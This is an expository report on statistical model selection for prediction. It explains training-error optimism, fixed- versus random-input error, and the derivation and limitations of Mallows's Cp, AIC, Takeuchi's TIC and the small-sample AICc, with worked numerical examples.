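# AIC, Mallows's Cp and Held-Out Error: How Prediction Models Are Selected

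## Why training error cannot choose a model

Model selection means choosing one statistical model from several candidates, usually after fitting them all to the same data. When the purpose is prediction, the best candidate is the one with the smallest error on new data, which the analyst has to estimate from existing data. In the early 1970s, the statisticians Colin Mallows and Hirotugu Akaike each proposed a formula for estimating this error, Mallows's Cp and the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Both formulas take a model's error on the data used to fit it and add a penalty for the number of parameters. Machine-learning researchers mostly keep part of the data out of the fitting and measure the error there. Both approaches are needed because a model's error on its training data underestimates its error on new data, and the gap tends to grow as the model becomes more flexible.

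### Models, losses and optimism

A model here is a rule that predicts an outcome y from an input x and has p adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line has two, an intercept and a slope. Fitting a model means choosing its parameter values using n training observations, each a pair of an input and an outcome. The usual assumption is that each outcome equals an unknown function of its input plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares, the most common fitting method, is to choose the parameter values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between outcomes and predictions.

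Many models predict a probability instead of a single value. Analysts usually fit these models using the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the model, at given parameter values, assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that make the likelihood largest. Analysts normally work with minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which adds up over independent observations. If a model gives a football kick an 80% chance of success, a success adds −log 0.8, or 0.22, to the total, and a miss adds −log 0.2, or 1.61. When the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, maximum likelihood and least squares give the same line.

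Shalizi (2019), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, treats both squared error and negative log-likelihood as loss functions, which measure how bad a prediction was. Training error is the average loss of a fitted model on the data used to fit it. Prediction error is its expected loss on new data. Even the best model has some prediction error because outcomes are noisy. A real model has more, because its form is usually somewhat wrong and its parameters are estimated from a finite sample.

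The optimism of a fitting procedure is its expected prediction error minus its expected training error. Shalizi explains where it comes from by splitting the training error at any given parameter setting into the prediction error at that setting plus a chance deviation that averages zero. Least squares minimises the sum of the two, so it tends to choose a setting where the chance deviation is negative. In his example, a line through the origin has a true slope of 5, and least squares on twenty noisy points returns 4.37. This estimate fits those twenty points better than the true slope does, but its expected squared error on new data is about 1.13, compared with 1.00 for the true slope.

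The optimism of training error depends on the amount of data per parameter. In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) fitted a two-parameter model to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player, predicting success or failure from the distance of the kick. The fitted rule got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, and Efron estimated the optimism of that error rate at only 0.012. When he refitted the model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066. In linear regression, optimism grows with the noise variance and the number of parameters, and shrinks as the sample size grows, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University.

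Training error can misrank the candidates because optimism rises with p. If every candidate had the same optimism, training error would be too low by the same amount for each and would still, on average, rank them correctly.

### Polynomials of rising degree

Shalizi shows the consequence with a small simulation. He drew twenty inputs from a standard normal distribution and computed each outcome as 7x² − 0.5x plus normal noise with variance 1, so the true curve is a parabola. He then used least squares to fit polynomials of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 9.

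The training error fell as the degree increased. It could not have risen, because the models are nested. Every quadratic is also a cubic with a leading coefficient of zero, so the best cubic fits the training data at least as well as the best quadratic. The same argument applies to any nested family fitted by minimising training error. Selecting the degree by training error would therefore lead to the absurd choice of a degree-19 polynomial, which has twenty parameters and can reach zero training error by passing through all twenty points, noise included.

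To measure prediction error, Shalizi drew 20,000 new observations from the same source and applied the ten fitted polynomials to them. The error was lowest at degree 2. The flat line and the straight line underfit because they are too rigid to follow the curve. The formula for the outcomes implies that no flat or straight line can have a squared error below about 99, while the true parabola has an error of 1. Above degree 2, the polynomials overfit. They matched chance patterns in the twenty training points that did not recur, and those that had fit the training data better than the quadratic did much worse on the new data. Some of this error arose because new points fell outside the range of the training inputs, which was roughly −2 to 2. About 900 of 20,000 draws from a standard normal distribution land outside that range, where there are no training data to constrain a ninth-degree polynomial.

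Statisticians usually explain this pattern in terms of bias and variance. If we refitted the model to many training samples, bias would be the error in the average prediction, and variance would be the spread of the predictions across samples. Raising the degree reduces bias and increases variance, so prediction error can fall and then rise. This pattern is common but, unlike the steady decline of training error, it is not mathematically guaranteed, and some families of models depart from it.

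### Choosing a model and estimating its error

Choosing among models only requires ranking them correctly by prediction error, so a criterion that underestimates every model's error by the same amount still leads to the right choice. Deciding whether the chosen model is accurate enough to use also requires a good estimate of how large its errors will be.

Choosing the model with the lowest measured error also makes that measurement too low, on average, as an estimate of the model's true error. Suppose ten models all have a true prediction error of 1.00, and an analyst measures each on separate new data with a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 0.92. Picking that model does no harm, since all ten are equally good, but 0.92 understates its error. Machine learning practitioners therefore usually divide the data into three sets. They fit the models on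 the training set, choose among them using the validation set, which is labelled data kept out of the fitting, and use the test set only to estimate the chosen model's error. Lecture slides from the University of Washington state that the error on test data is unbiased only if those data played no part in training the model or selecting its complexity.

Breaking that condition can make the error estimate far too low. The course notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* simulate 100 observations of an outcome that is pure noise with variance 1, along with 500 unrelated candidate predictors. A stepwise search over all the data picks 25 of the predictors. The notes then estimate the resulting regression's error by predicting each observation from a fit to the other 99. This gives 0.217, but no model can have an expected squared error below 1 here. The estimate is too low because the search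 had already used the left-out observations to choose the predictors.

Choosing the best predictor is also different from finding the true model. Shalizi points out that a model with the Earth at the centre of the universe can predict the positions of the planets very well, though its parameters refer to nothing real. With few data, a false but simple model can even predict better than a correctly specified one, because its parameter estimates vary much less. In least squares with twenty observations and a noise variance of 1, for example, estimating one more coefficient adds 0.05 to the expected squared error at the training inputs. Leaving out a real effect therefore improves prediction if the omission adds less than 0.05 to that error, after the other terms have absorbed what they can of the effect.

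Different criteria serve these two aims. According to *Information criteria* (McDonald, 2023), in large samples AIC should pick the model that predicts best, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty per parameter grows with n, should pick the true model. The rest of this report is about prediction.

### Old inputs or new ones

"Error on new data" is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify where the new inputs come from. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) formally define the possibilities in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*. In what follows, f̂ denotes the fitted model.

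Fixed-input error keeps the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and draws a new outcome yᵢ* at each of them:

fixed-input error = E[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ* − f̂(xᵢ))²]

Random-input error draws a wholly new pair (x₀, y₀) from the population that supplied the training data:

random-input error = E[(y₀ − f̂(x₀))²]

Efron's field goals are a case of fixed-input error. His optimism of 0.012 refers to a hypothetical second set of 100 kicks from the same distances as the original 100, where only the successes and misses can change. For random-input error, Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, imagine a teacher who has a freshman class fill in a questionnaire with 40 responses and regresses the first response on the other 39. The next year, the teacher gives the questionnaire to a new class and tests the old equation on their answers. The new students' 39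 input responses will differ from last year's, so the inputs change along with the outcomes.

The gap between the two errors can be large. Breiman and Spector simulated regressions with 40 variables, 60 observations and a noise variance of 1, and measured how far the full model's error exceeded the noise variance. With fixed inputs, the excess is about 0.7 per observation. With random inputs, it was about 2 when the inputs were normally distributed and more than 5 when their distribution was skewed and long-tailed. The differences were smaller with 160 observations.

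The polynomial example shows the same contrast. Shalizi's 20,000 test points had new inputs, so he measured random-input error. If he had drawn new outcomes at the original twenty inputs, the expected error would have been 1.15 for the quadratic and 1.5 for the ninth-degree polynomial, because the expected error of a least-squares model that contains the true curve exceeds the noise variance by σ²p/n. The quadratic would still have the lower error, but overfitting would look mild.

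Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares, the random-input error averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the fixed-input error averaged the same way. It can be smaller for other methods, such as heavily penalised ridge regression, a variant of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) write in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the two errors generally behave alike when the functions are smooth and n is large compared with p. They can behave quite differently with many inputs or jagged functions.

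Fixed-input error and random-input error can favour different models. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives an example with k-nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outcomes of the k training points closest to the input. She used 100 training points with five input variables and, in one run, no noise. In that run, k = 1 has the lowest fixed-input error, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour and the prediction is exact. An intermediate k has the lowest random-input error, because a new input has no exact match in the training data and the average of several points around it can be closer to the truth than the single nearest one.

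In *Some Comments on Cp* (1973), Mallows states that the inputs "are to be taken as fixed design variables" and not as a random sample from a population, so Cp estimates fixed-input error. He also sketched a version for predictions over some other region of inputs. Fixed-input error suits a designed experiment, in which the researcher sets the inputs and could set them again. In machine learning, a model usually has to handle images or sentences that were not in its training set. Patil and colleagues call random-input error the perspective of interest in nearly all modern machine-learning problems, and Curth likewise describes the field as almost exclusively interested in new inputs.

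Efron noted that fixed-input error has the practical advantage of being much easier to estimate. In his small experiment with twenty trials, Cp estimated fixed-input error with a mean squared error of 0.35, while cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a model fitted without it, estimated random-input error with a mean squared error of 1.47. He thought a steady estimate of a slightly wrong quantity might be better for comparing models than an erratic estimate of the right one, though he called the evidence far from overwhelming. Breiman and Spector took the opposite view for observational data. In their random-input simulations, Cp and similar formulas were highly biased when used to select a model, and cross-validation and the bootstrap (refitting to resampled data) did best.

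### Two ways to correct the error

One strategy is to correct the training error by adding a theoretical estimate of its optimism. The sum estimates prediction error, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest sum. Cp and AIC are penalised criteria of this kind. They use every observation for fitting and need only one fit per model, but they depend on assumptions about the noise and the model, and in their standard form they estimate prediction error only at the inputs in the training data.

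The alternative is to measure the error on data not used to fit the model, either in a separate validation set or by cross-validation. This requires no formula for the optimism and no count of parameters, and as McDonald notes, it estimates the error on new pairs of inputs and outcomes. A validation set leaves less data for fitting, while cross-validation takes more computing time because it usually fits each model several times.

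## Mallows's Cp: deriving a penalty of twice the parameter count

For squared error at fixed inputs, the optimism of training error depends only on how the fitted values vary with the training outcomes. For least squares, the optimism is 2σ²p/n. Mallows's Cp is the training error plus an estimate of this optimism, written on a different scale.

### The optimism theorem

Write ŷᵢ for the fitted value f̂(xᵢ). The new outcome yᵢ* has the same mean and variance as yᵢ but independent noise. Expanding the squared error for the new and the old outcome gives

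E[(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)²] = E[yᵢ*²] − 2E[yᵢ*ŷᵢ] + E[ŷᵢ²]

E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = E[yᵢ²] − 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] + E[ŷᵢ²]

Now subtract the training line from the new-outcome line. The squared outcomes cancel because yᵢ and yᵢ* have the same mean and variance, and the squared fitted values are identical. This leaves 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[yᵢ*ŷᵢ]. The new outcome played no part in the fitting, so it is independent of ŷᵢ, and E[yᵢ*ŷᵢ] equals E[yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]. The difference is therefore twice the covariance between an outcome and its own fitted value. Averaging over the n observations gives

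optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Patil and colleagues call this result Efron's optimism theorem, after Efron's 1986 and 2004 papers. Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism*, trace the idea to Mallows. In 1986, Efron proved a more general version that also covers yes-or-no outcomes and other measures of error. The algebra makes no assumption about the fitting method, so the result applies to decision trees as well as straight lines.

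The covariance measures how closely a fitted value follows the noise in its own outcome. If the analyst fixes the predictions before seeing the data, the covariance is zero and the training error has no optimism. If a model reproduces every training outcome exactly, each covariance is σ² and the optimism is 2σ². Its training error is zero, but its expected error on new outcomes at the same inputs is 2σ², because the old noise in the prediction and the new noise in the outcome each contribute σ².

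### Why least squares gives pσ²

In least squares, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼyⱼ, and the weights depend only on the inputs. The weights form the matrix H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X has a row for each observation and a column for each parameter. If the noise is uncorrelated across observations and has variance σ², only the term Hᵢᵢyᵢ contributes to the covariance between yᵢ and ŷᵢ, so Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ.

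The summed covariance is then σ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Moving the last factor of a matrix product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so if no column of X is redundant,

trace[X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ] = trace[(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX] = trace[I] = p

where I is the p-by-p identity matrix. The summed covariance is pσ², and the optimism is 2σ²p/n.

This is easier to see in small models. If the model is only an intercept, every fitted value is the mean of the outcomes. Each outcome has a weight of 1/n in its own prediction, and the n weights add up to 1. Fitting a straight line adds (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² to each weight, where x̄ is the mean input. These additions are larger for points far from the mean, and they sum to 1, so the total is 2.

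The factor of two arises because fitting noise has two effects of equal size. When the model contains the true function, estimating p parameters lowers the expected training error to σ²(1 − p/n) and raises the expected error on new outcomes to σ²(1 + p/n). For Shalizi's quadratic, where the noise variance is 1, these errors are 0.85 and 1.15. If the model leaves out part of the true function, both errors increase by the same squared bias, which cancels in their difference. The penalty is therefore still correct for misspecified models, which make up most of the candidates in any comparison.

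### The Cp formula

Mallows developed the idea around Christmas 1963 in discussions with the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, and chose the letter C in Daniel's honour. He described the method publicly in 1964, nine years before the paper that statisticians now cite.

Mallows judged a fitted model by the sum of squared distances between its fitted values and the true means, divided by σ². The expected value of this quantity is p + B/σ², where B is the model's squared bias summed over the training inputs. The analyst cannot observe it, but can observe the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is n times the training error and has an expected value of (n − p)σ² + B. Dividing RSS by σ², subtracting n and adding 2p gives the right expectation. With an estimate σ̂² in place of the unknown variance, the formula is

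Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p

Carnegie Mellon University's notes use another version, RSS/n + 2σ̂²p/n, which is the training error plus the estimated optimism. Multiplying Cp by σ̂²/n and adding σ̂² gives this version. Since n and σ̂² are the same for every candidate, both versions rank the models identically. The notes' version estimates prediction error in the units of the data. Mallows's version is convenient for a graph, because a model with negligible bias should score about p and bias raises the score. Mallows plotted Cp against p for many subsets of the available terms and looked for points near the line Cp = p.

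### Where the noise estimate comes from

The analyst usually fits the largest model under consideration and computes σ̂² = RSS/(n − p) from that fit. Dividing by n − p instead of n corrects for the noise absorbed in fitting the p parameters. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, a 2025 paper on combining regressions, still describes the largest fitted model as the typical source of σ̂².

This choice fixes the full model's Cp at p, whatever the data, because its RSS/σ̂² is n − p by construction and (n − p) − n + 2p = p. A score of p is therefore not evidence that the full model fits well. All the candidates must share one noise estimate for the same reason. If σ̂² were computed from each candidate's own residuals, every Cp would equal its model's parameter count, and the smallest model would be selected however badly it fitted.

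According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, the estimate is unbiased if the true model uses only some of the full model's terms. If the full model omits a term that belongs in the true model, its residuals contain bias as well as noise, so σ̂² tends to be too large and the penalty too heavy. Efron counted this as a difference from cross-validation, which does not require a model that is sure to contain the true one. In his small experiment, a needlessly large full model did no harm. Cp estimated fixed-input error with a mean squared error of 0.33 when σ̂² came from a fifth-degree polynomial, compared with 0.35 when it came from the correct quadratic.

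A larger full model leaves fewer degrees of freedom, n − p, for estimating the noise variance. With normal noise, the standard deviation of σ̂² is σ²√(2/(n − p)), which is 16% of the true variance when n − p is 80 and 63% when n − p is 5. When p equals n, RSS and n − p are both zero, so the full model provides no estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has 100 observations and three nested models, with 3, 6 and 20 parameters. Their residual sums of squares are 130, 97 and 80. The largest model gives σ̂² = 80/(100 − 20) = 1, so the scores are

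- p = 3: 130 − 100 + 6 = 36
- p = 6: 97 − 100 + 12 = 9
- p = 20: 80 − 100 + 40 = 20

The six-parameter model has the lowest estimated prediction error, although the largest model has the lowest training error. On the scale of prediction error, the three estimates are 1.36, 1.09 and 1.20.

The next table shows what happens if the analyst uses a noise estimate that is half or twice as large.

| Parameters | RSS | Cp, σ̂² = 0.5 | Cp, σ̂² = 1 | Cp, σ̂² = 2 |
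|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 166 | 36 | −29 |
| 6 | 97 | 106 | 9 | −39.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 | −20 |

Halving the estimate σ̂² changes the choice to the largest model, but doubling it does not change the choice. The middle model is chosen for any σ̂² between about 0.61 and 5.5, so in this example an underestimate is much riskier than an overestimate. Scores can be negative because an inflated σ̂² makes every model's residuals look smaller than noise alone would produce.

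Massart and Rivoirard (2025) proved in *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* that severely underestimating the noise variance causes a general failure of Cp. They added a penalty of κσ² per parameter to RSS, where σ² is the true noise variance, so Cp with the correct variance has κ = 2. If κ is below 1 and the largest model is big enough, the criterion will almost certainly select a model with at least half as many parameters as the largest one, whatever the true function. Cp has κ below 1 when its noise variance estimate is less than half the true value. For nested models with κ above 1, the expected error of the selected model, measured against the true means, stays within a constant multiple of the best candidate's.

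The sudden change at κ = 1 gives another way to set the penalty. An analyst can raise the penalty per parameter until the selected model abruptly shrinks, which should happen near σ², and then double that value to get Cp's penalty.

### Mallows's warnings about the lowest score

Mallows wrote that his analysis did not support treating the subset with the lowest Cp as the "best" one. He valued the Cp plot mainly because it helps a statistician see the structure of the data and recognise ambiguities.

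Small differences in Cp are often due to chance. Adding one term changes Cp by 2 − t², where t is the term's t-statistic, its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. If the term is useless, t² averages about 1, so Cp rises by about 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Mallows hoped these figures would "give pause" to anyone who read meaning into differences of a few units. In the worked example, if the 14 extra terms in the largest model were all useless, its Cp should exceed the middle model's by about 14, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual gap of 11 is consistent with that. The gap of 27 between the three-parameter and six-parameter models is far too large to be chance.

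Mallows then worked out how well the minimum-Cp rule performs when the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the columns of X are uncorrelated and each coefficient can be estimated separately. He also assumed that n is large enough to ignore the error in σ̂². Since a term lowers Cp only if t² exceeds 2, the rule keeps the terms whose t-statistic is above √2, or about 1.41, in absolute value. A term whose true coefficient is zero passes this test 15.73% of the time, so the rule is much more permissive than the conventional 5% test, which requires a t-statistic of about 1.96.

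He compared the minimum-Cp rule with keeping every term. He measured error as the scaled squared distance from the true means, which leaves out the noise that no model can predict. Each term in the full fit adds 1 to the expected error. Under the minimum-Cp rule, the amount a term adds depends on its true coefficient divided by its standard error. This amount is below 1 only when the ratio is below 0.78 in absolute value, and it peaks at 1.65 when the ratio is 1.88. If every term has that ratio, the rule's expected error is 165% of the full fit's.

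Terms of this middling size add the most error because they matter but are hard to detect. At a ratio of 1.88, the rule drops a term about 32% of the time, and each omission adds 1.88², or about 3.5, to the error. The worst case is worse under a stricter test, since selecting terms at the 5% level can raise the error to 246% of the full fit's. But if all the terms are useless, the minimum-Cp rule cuts the error to about 57% of the full fit's. The rule therefore helps when most candidate terms have little or no effect, and Mallows concluded that nobody could recommend it universally. He got a better result when he extended Cp to ridge regression, where minimising the criterion shrinks coefficients instead of deleting them.

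Mallows took his example with real data from a 1966 paper by J. W. Gorman and R. J. Toman, who computed Cp for 58 subsets of ten candidate variables. He constructed a joint confidence region for all ten coefficients and counted a subset as acceptable if the region contained a point where all the omitted coefficients were zero. He could not rule out 39 of the 58 subsets, which had between 7 and 10 parameters. The test tends to be generous, since it accepts an adequate subset at least as often as its nominal level requires, and Mallows called this not completely satisfying. Even so, with 39 subsets still acceptable, there is little reason to single out one as the best.

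Mallows thought that the minimum-Cp rule does badly when many subsets have similar scores, and that no other selection rule would be reliable then either. The Cp plot at least shows these near-ties. Two decades later, Mallows (1995) gave a formula for estimating the rule's risk in problems with many weak effects. Gilmour suggested testing whether the model with the lowest Cp is better than a simpler one.

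### What the penalty assumes

A penalty of 2σ̂²p on RSS depends on several conditions:

- The new outcomes occur at the training inputs. Newly drawn inputs generally call for a larger correction.
- The noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance at every input. If the variance differs, the summed covariance is Σ σᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where σᵢ² is the noise variance at input i. This exceeds p times the average variance when the noise is greatest at extreme inputs, because those points also have the largest weights. The noise does not have to be normal.
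- A usable estimate of σ² is available. In practice this usually requires a full model that contains the true function and has clearly fewer parameters than there are observations.
- The fit is linear in the outcomes. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) expresses this as multiplying the outcomes by a fixed, known matrix. For least squares that matrix is H, and its trace is p. The optimism theorem holds for other methods too, but the summed covariance need not be pσ².
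- The analyst chose the model's terms without searching the same outcomes. After a search, the weights in H depend on the outcomes, and the proof that the summed covariance is pσ² no longer works.

Searching for the best model can greatly increase the correct penalty. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, simulated 20 observations with ten correlated candidate variables and used best-subset selection, which compares every possible subset. At a setting where the selected model averaged slightly fewer than three variables, the summed covariance was about 9σ². The correct penalty was therefore that of a nine-parameter model chosen in advance, about three times the penalty based on the number of selected variables.

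Tibshirani also derived an exact formula for the summed covariance when the inputs are orthogonal and the model with the lowest Cp is selected. With 100 useless variables, this rule keeps about 16 on average, but the summed covariance is about 57σ². The Cp penalty is based only on the number of variables kept, so it doesn't account for the search that selected them.

The lowest Cp score is therefore too optimistic about the model it selects. Tibshirani and Rosset's *Excess Optimism* cites a rough calculation by the statistician Leo Breiman for a search over all subsets of p useless orthogonal variables. The score fell short of the selected model's expected total squared error by about 0.84pσ², or 84σ² for 100 variables. Tibshirani and Rosset found a much smaller shortfall with nested models. When there is no real effect to find, it is at most 20σ² however many models the analyst compares,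 or 0.2 per observation with 100 observations and a noise variance of 1. They also proved that the selected model's expected error exceeds that of the best single candidate by no more than the shortfall.

Massart and Rivoirard point out that the original argument shows Cp is right on average for each individual model, but does not show that every score in a long list is close to its expected value. A constant penalty per parameter is enough for their guarantee when the candidate models are nested, or when the number of models of each size grows only polynomially with the size. For richer collections, such as all subsets of many variables, the guarantee requires a penalty that also accounts for the number of models compared.

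## AIC: deriving the penalty from expected log-likelihood

Mallows's formula covers least squares. The Akaike information criterion makes the same kind of correction for any model fitted by maximum likelihood, including models of counts, yes-or-no outcomes and time series. On average, a fitted model's log-likelihood is about p higher on its training data than on an equally large set of new data. AIC subtracts p to correct for this and multiplies the result by −2:

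AIC = −2 log L + 2p

Here L is the likelihood of the training data at the fitted parameters. The analyst selects the model with the lowest AIC. The factor of −2 is a convention and does not affect which model is selected.

Akaike published the argument in 1973 in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*. De Leeuw (2011), in a commentary of the same title, describes the original as an ideas paper. Akaike gave expansions without precise conditions and mixed exact equalities with approximate ones. Later statisticians tidied the argument into two short steps, which Cavanaugh and Neath set out in full in *The Akaike information criterion* (2019).

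### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Suppose the data come from an unknown probability distribution g, and a model with parameters θ assigns the probability (or density) f(y | θ) to an outcome y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL = E[log g(y)] − E[log f(y | θ)]

where both expectations are over new outcomes from g. It measures how far the model's log-likelihood falls short of the true distribution's on an average new outcome. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

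If a football kick has a true 80% chance of success, and two models put the chance at 70% and 60%, the models' expected log-likelihoods are −0.526 and −0.592. The true distribution's is −0.500, so the models' divergences from it are 0.026 and 0.092. An analyst would not know the −0.500, but it enters both divergences equally, so the gap between the models is 0.066 with or without it.

Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023) use this cancellation in *Information criteria for model selection* to reduce the problem to estimating each model's expected log-likelihood on new data. The drawback is that an AIC score is meaningful only relative to the other candidates' scores, so the model with the lowest score may still be poor.

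### The two Taylor expansions

Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of the n training observations, and let Q(θ) be the expected log-likelihood of n new ones. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ maximises ℓ, and the best attainable value θ₀ maximises Q. The analyst can compute ℓ(θ̂), which is log L, but wants to know Q(θ̂).

Both functions curve downwards from their peaks. Let H be minus the expected matrix of second derivatives of log f(y | θ) at θ₀, so that H describes the curvature per observation. The first expansion approximates ℓ around its peak θ̂:

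ℓ(θ₀) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − (n/2)(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀)

There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a peak. The second expansion approximates Q around its own peak, θ₀:

Q(θ̂) ≈ Q(θ₀) − (n/2)(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀)

Since θ₀ does not depend on the training sample, ℓ(θ₀) equals Q(θ₀) on average. The fitted model's training log-likelihood therefore exceeds Q(θ₀), the best attainable expected log-likelihood, by the quadratic term on average, and its expected log-likelihood falls below Q(θ₀) by the same amount.

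If the model is correct and n is large, θ̂ is approximately normal around θ₀ with covariance matrix H⁻¹/n. The term n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀) then behaves like the sum of p squared standard normal variables, so its average is p. Each of the two gaps averages half of this, p/2, so their sum averages p. Cp has the same structure, because fitting lowers the training error and raises the error on new outcomes by equal amounts.

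### Where the assumptions enter

Both expansions need a single best parameter value θ₀, inside the range of allowed values, that θ̂ approaches as n grows. This condition fails when an analyst fits a mixture of two normal distributions to data from only one. The weight on the second component can be zero, and its mean can then take any value without changing the predictions. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates AIC with a common use, choosing the number of components in a mixture, but the derivation does not support this use once there are more components than the data require.

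The first expansion also assumes fitting has reached the maximum of the likelihood. If the analyst stops early, the slope at the fitted value is not zero and the first-order term remains. The curvature matrix H must be invertible, because the covariance of θ̂ is H⁻¹/n. If the log-likelihood is flat in some direction, the data cannot determine the parameters in that direction and the formula no longer holds.

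When n is large relative to p, θ̂ is approximately normal, and we can drop the higher-order terms and use the same H in both expansions. *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that textbook proofs still skip a step. The dropped terms become small with high probability, but rare large values could keep their average from vanishing. Li and colleagues complete the proof under somewhat stronger conditions, including a bound on the average fourth power of the estimation error, and extend the result to weakly dependent time series.

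The last assumption is that the model is correct, meaning that some value of θ reproduces the true distribution exactly. Only the covariance H⁻¹/n depends on this assumption.

### Takeuchi's penalty for wrong models

The gradient of log f(y | θ) at θ₀ shows how strongly a single observation pulls on each parameter. Its average is zero, since θ₀ maximises the expected log-likelihood. Let C be its second moment, the expected product of the gradient with its own transpose. Setting the slope of ℓ to zero gives, for large n,

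θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹ × (average gradient over the training data)

The average gradient has covariance C/n, so θ̂ has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n. Putting this into the quadratic term gives an average of tr(H⁻¹C) where the earlier argument gave p. The result is the criterion that Kei Takeuchi published in Japanese in 1976:

TIC = −2 log L + 2 tr(H⁻¹C)

For a correct model, C equals H because the total probability under f is 1 at every θ, so its second derivative with respect to θ, which works out to C − H, is zero. The trace is then that of the p-by-p identity matrix, which is p, so TIC reduces to AIC.

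Suppose an analyst fits a mean to data and assumes that the variance is 1 when it is 4. The gradient for one observation is y − θ, whose second moment is 4, and the curvature is 1. Takeuchi's penalty is therefore 4, while AIC's is 1 (8 and 2 after doubling). A direct calculation also gives 4. Under the assumed variance, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of squared errors. That sum averages 4(n − 1) on the training data and 4(n + 1) on new data, and half the difference is 4.

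Estimating the variance as well would fix this example only if the noise is normal. When both the mean and the variance are fitted, the penalty is 1 + (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Normal noise has κ = 3, which gives the usual penalty of 2. Noise from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has κ = 9, which gives a penalty of 5.

TIC is nonetheless rarely used. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, attribute this to the computation it requires, although researchers have since approximated it for neural networks. Cavanaugh and Neath add that estimates of the trace can be highly variable when the model is wrong, which is when the correction matters. They also argue that AIC rarely needs the correction, because a badly wrong model fits so poorly that an error in its penalty makes no difference. The variance example supports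 this argument if a rival model has the right variance. The rival's expected log-likelihood is then higher by about 0.81 per observation, or 81 over 100 observations, while the error in the penalty is only 3.

This defence fails if all the candidates share the same mistake. If every regression in a comparison assumes a variance of 1 when the truth is 4, the penalty for each extra coefficient is a quarter of what it should be, which is half the true noise variance on the scale of RSS. This is below Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart's minimal penalty of one noise variance per parameter, so selection tends to choose very large models.

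### AIC in regression

With normal noise of known variance σ², minus twice the log-likelihood of a regression is RSS/σ² + n log(2πσ²). Adding 2p gives

AIC = RSS/σ² + 2p + constant

which is Cp with the true variance, apart from a constant that all the candidates share. The two criteria therefore rank the models identically. Akaike pointed out the equivalence himself in 1973, according to de Leeuw.

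AIC's penalty requires a correct model, whereas Cp's holds even if the regression leaves out part of the true function. This is because Cp treats the inputs as fixed, so the misfit at each input is a constant and does not make the estimates vary. When the inputs are random, the misfit changes from sample to sample and makes the estimates vary more, as extra noise would, so C is larger than H.

Analysts seldom know σ². Maximum likelihood estimates it as RSS/n, separately for each model, and AIC becomes

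AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2p + constant

The variance is now a fitted parameter too, but it adds the same 2 to every score. Unlike Cp, this version doesn't need a noise estimate from a full model, because a poor fit still raises the score through the logarithm.

### The correction for small samples

Estimating the variance from each model's own residuals causes trouble when p is a sizeable fraction of n. A large model leaves small residuals, so its estimate of the variance is too low and its predictions are overconfident. In linear regression with normal noise, a correct model and new outcomes at the training inputs, the cost has an exact formula. The squared errors on n new outcomes add up to (n + p)σ² on average. Dividing by the estimated variance in place of the true one multiplies this by n/(n − p − 2) and removes σ². On the training data, the corresponding sum is always n, because the variance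 estimate is RSS/n. The right penalty is the difference:

n(n + p)/(n − p − 2) − n = 2(p + 1) × n/(n − p − 2)

AIC charges only 2(p + 1), counting the variance as a parameter. The corrected criterion, AICc, adds the rest:

AICc = AIC + 2(p + 1)(p + 2)/(n − p − 2)

Nariaki Sugiura derived the correction for linear regression in 1978, and Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai extended it to nonlinear regression and autoregressive time series in 1989. With 100 observations, it adds 0.4 to the penalty for a model with 3 coefficients and 11.8 for one with 20. With 40 observations and 20 coefficients, the correct penalty is 93, while AIC's is 42. Cavanaugh and Neath warn that AIC may favour needlessly large models in such cases, and they recommend using AICc routinely wherever someone has derived it. AICc is less general than AIC because its form depends on the type of model.

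An autoregression predicts each value of a series from earlier ones. In one of Akaike's examples, Peter Whittle had used successive likelihood-ratio tests to choose an autoregression with 4 lagged terms, while AIC selected 65 for the same data. Akaike took this as a warning about successive tests, but we can't tell from the two numbers alone which model would have predicted better.

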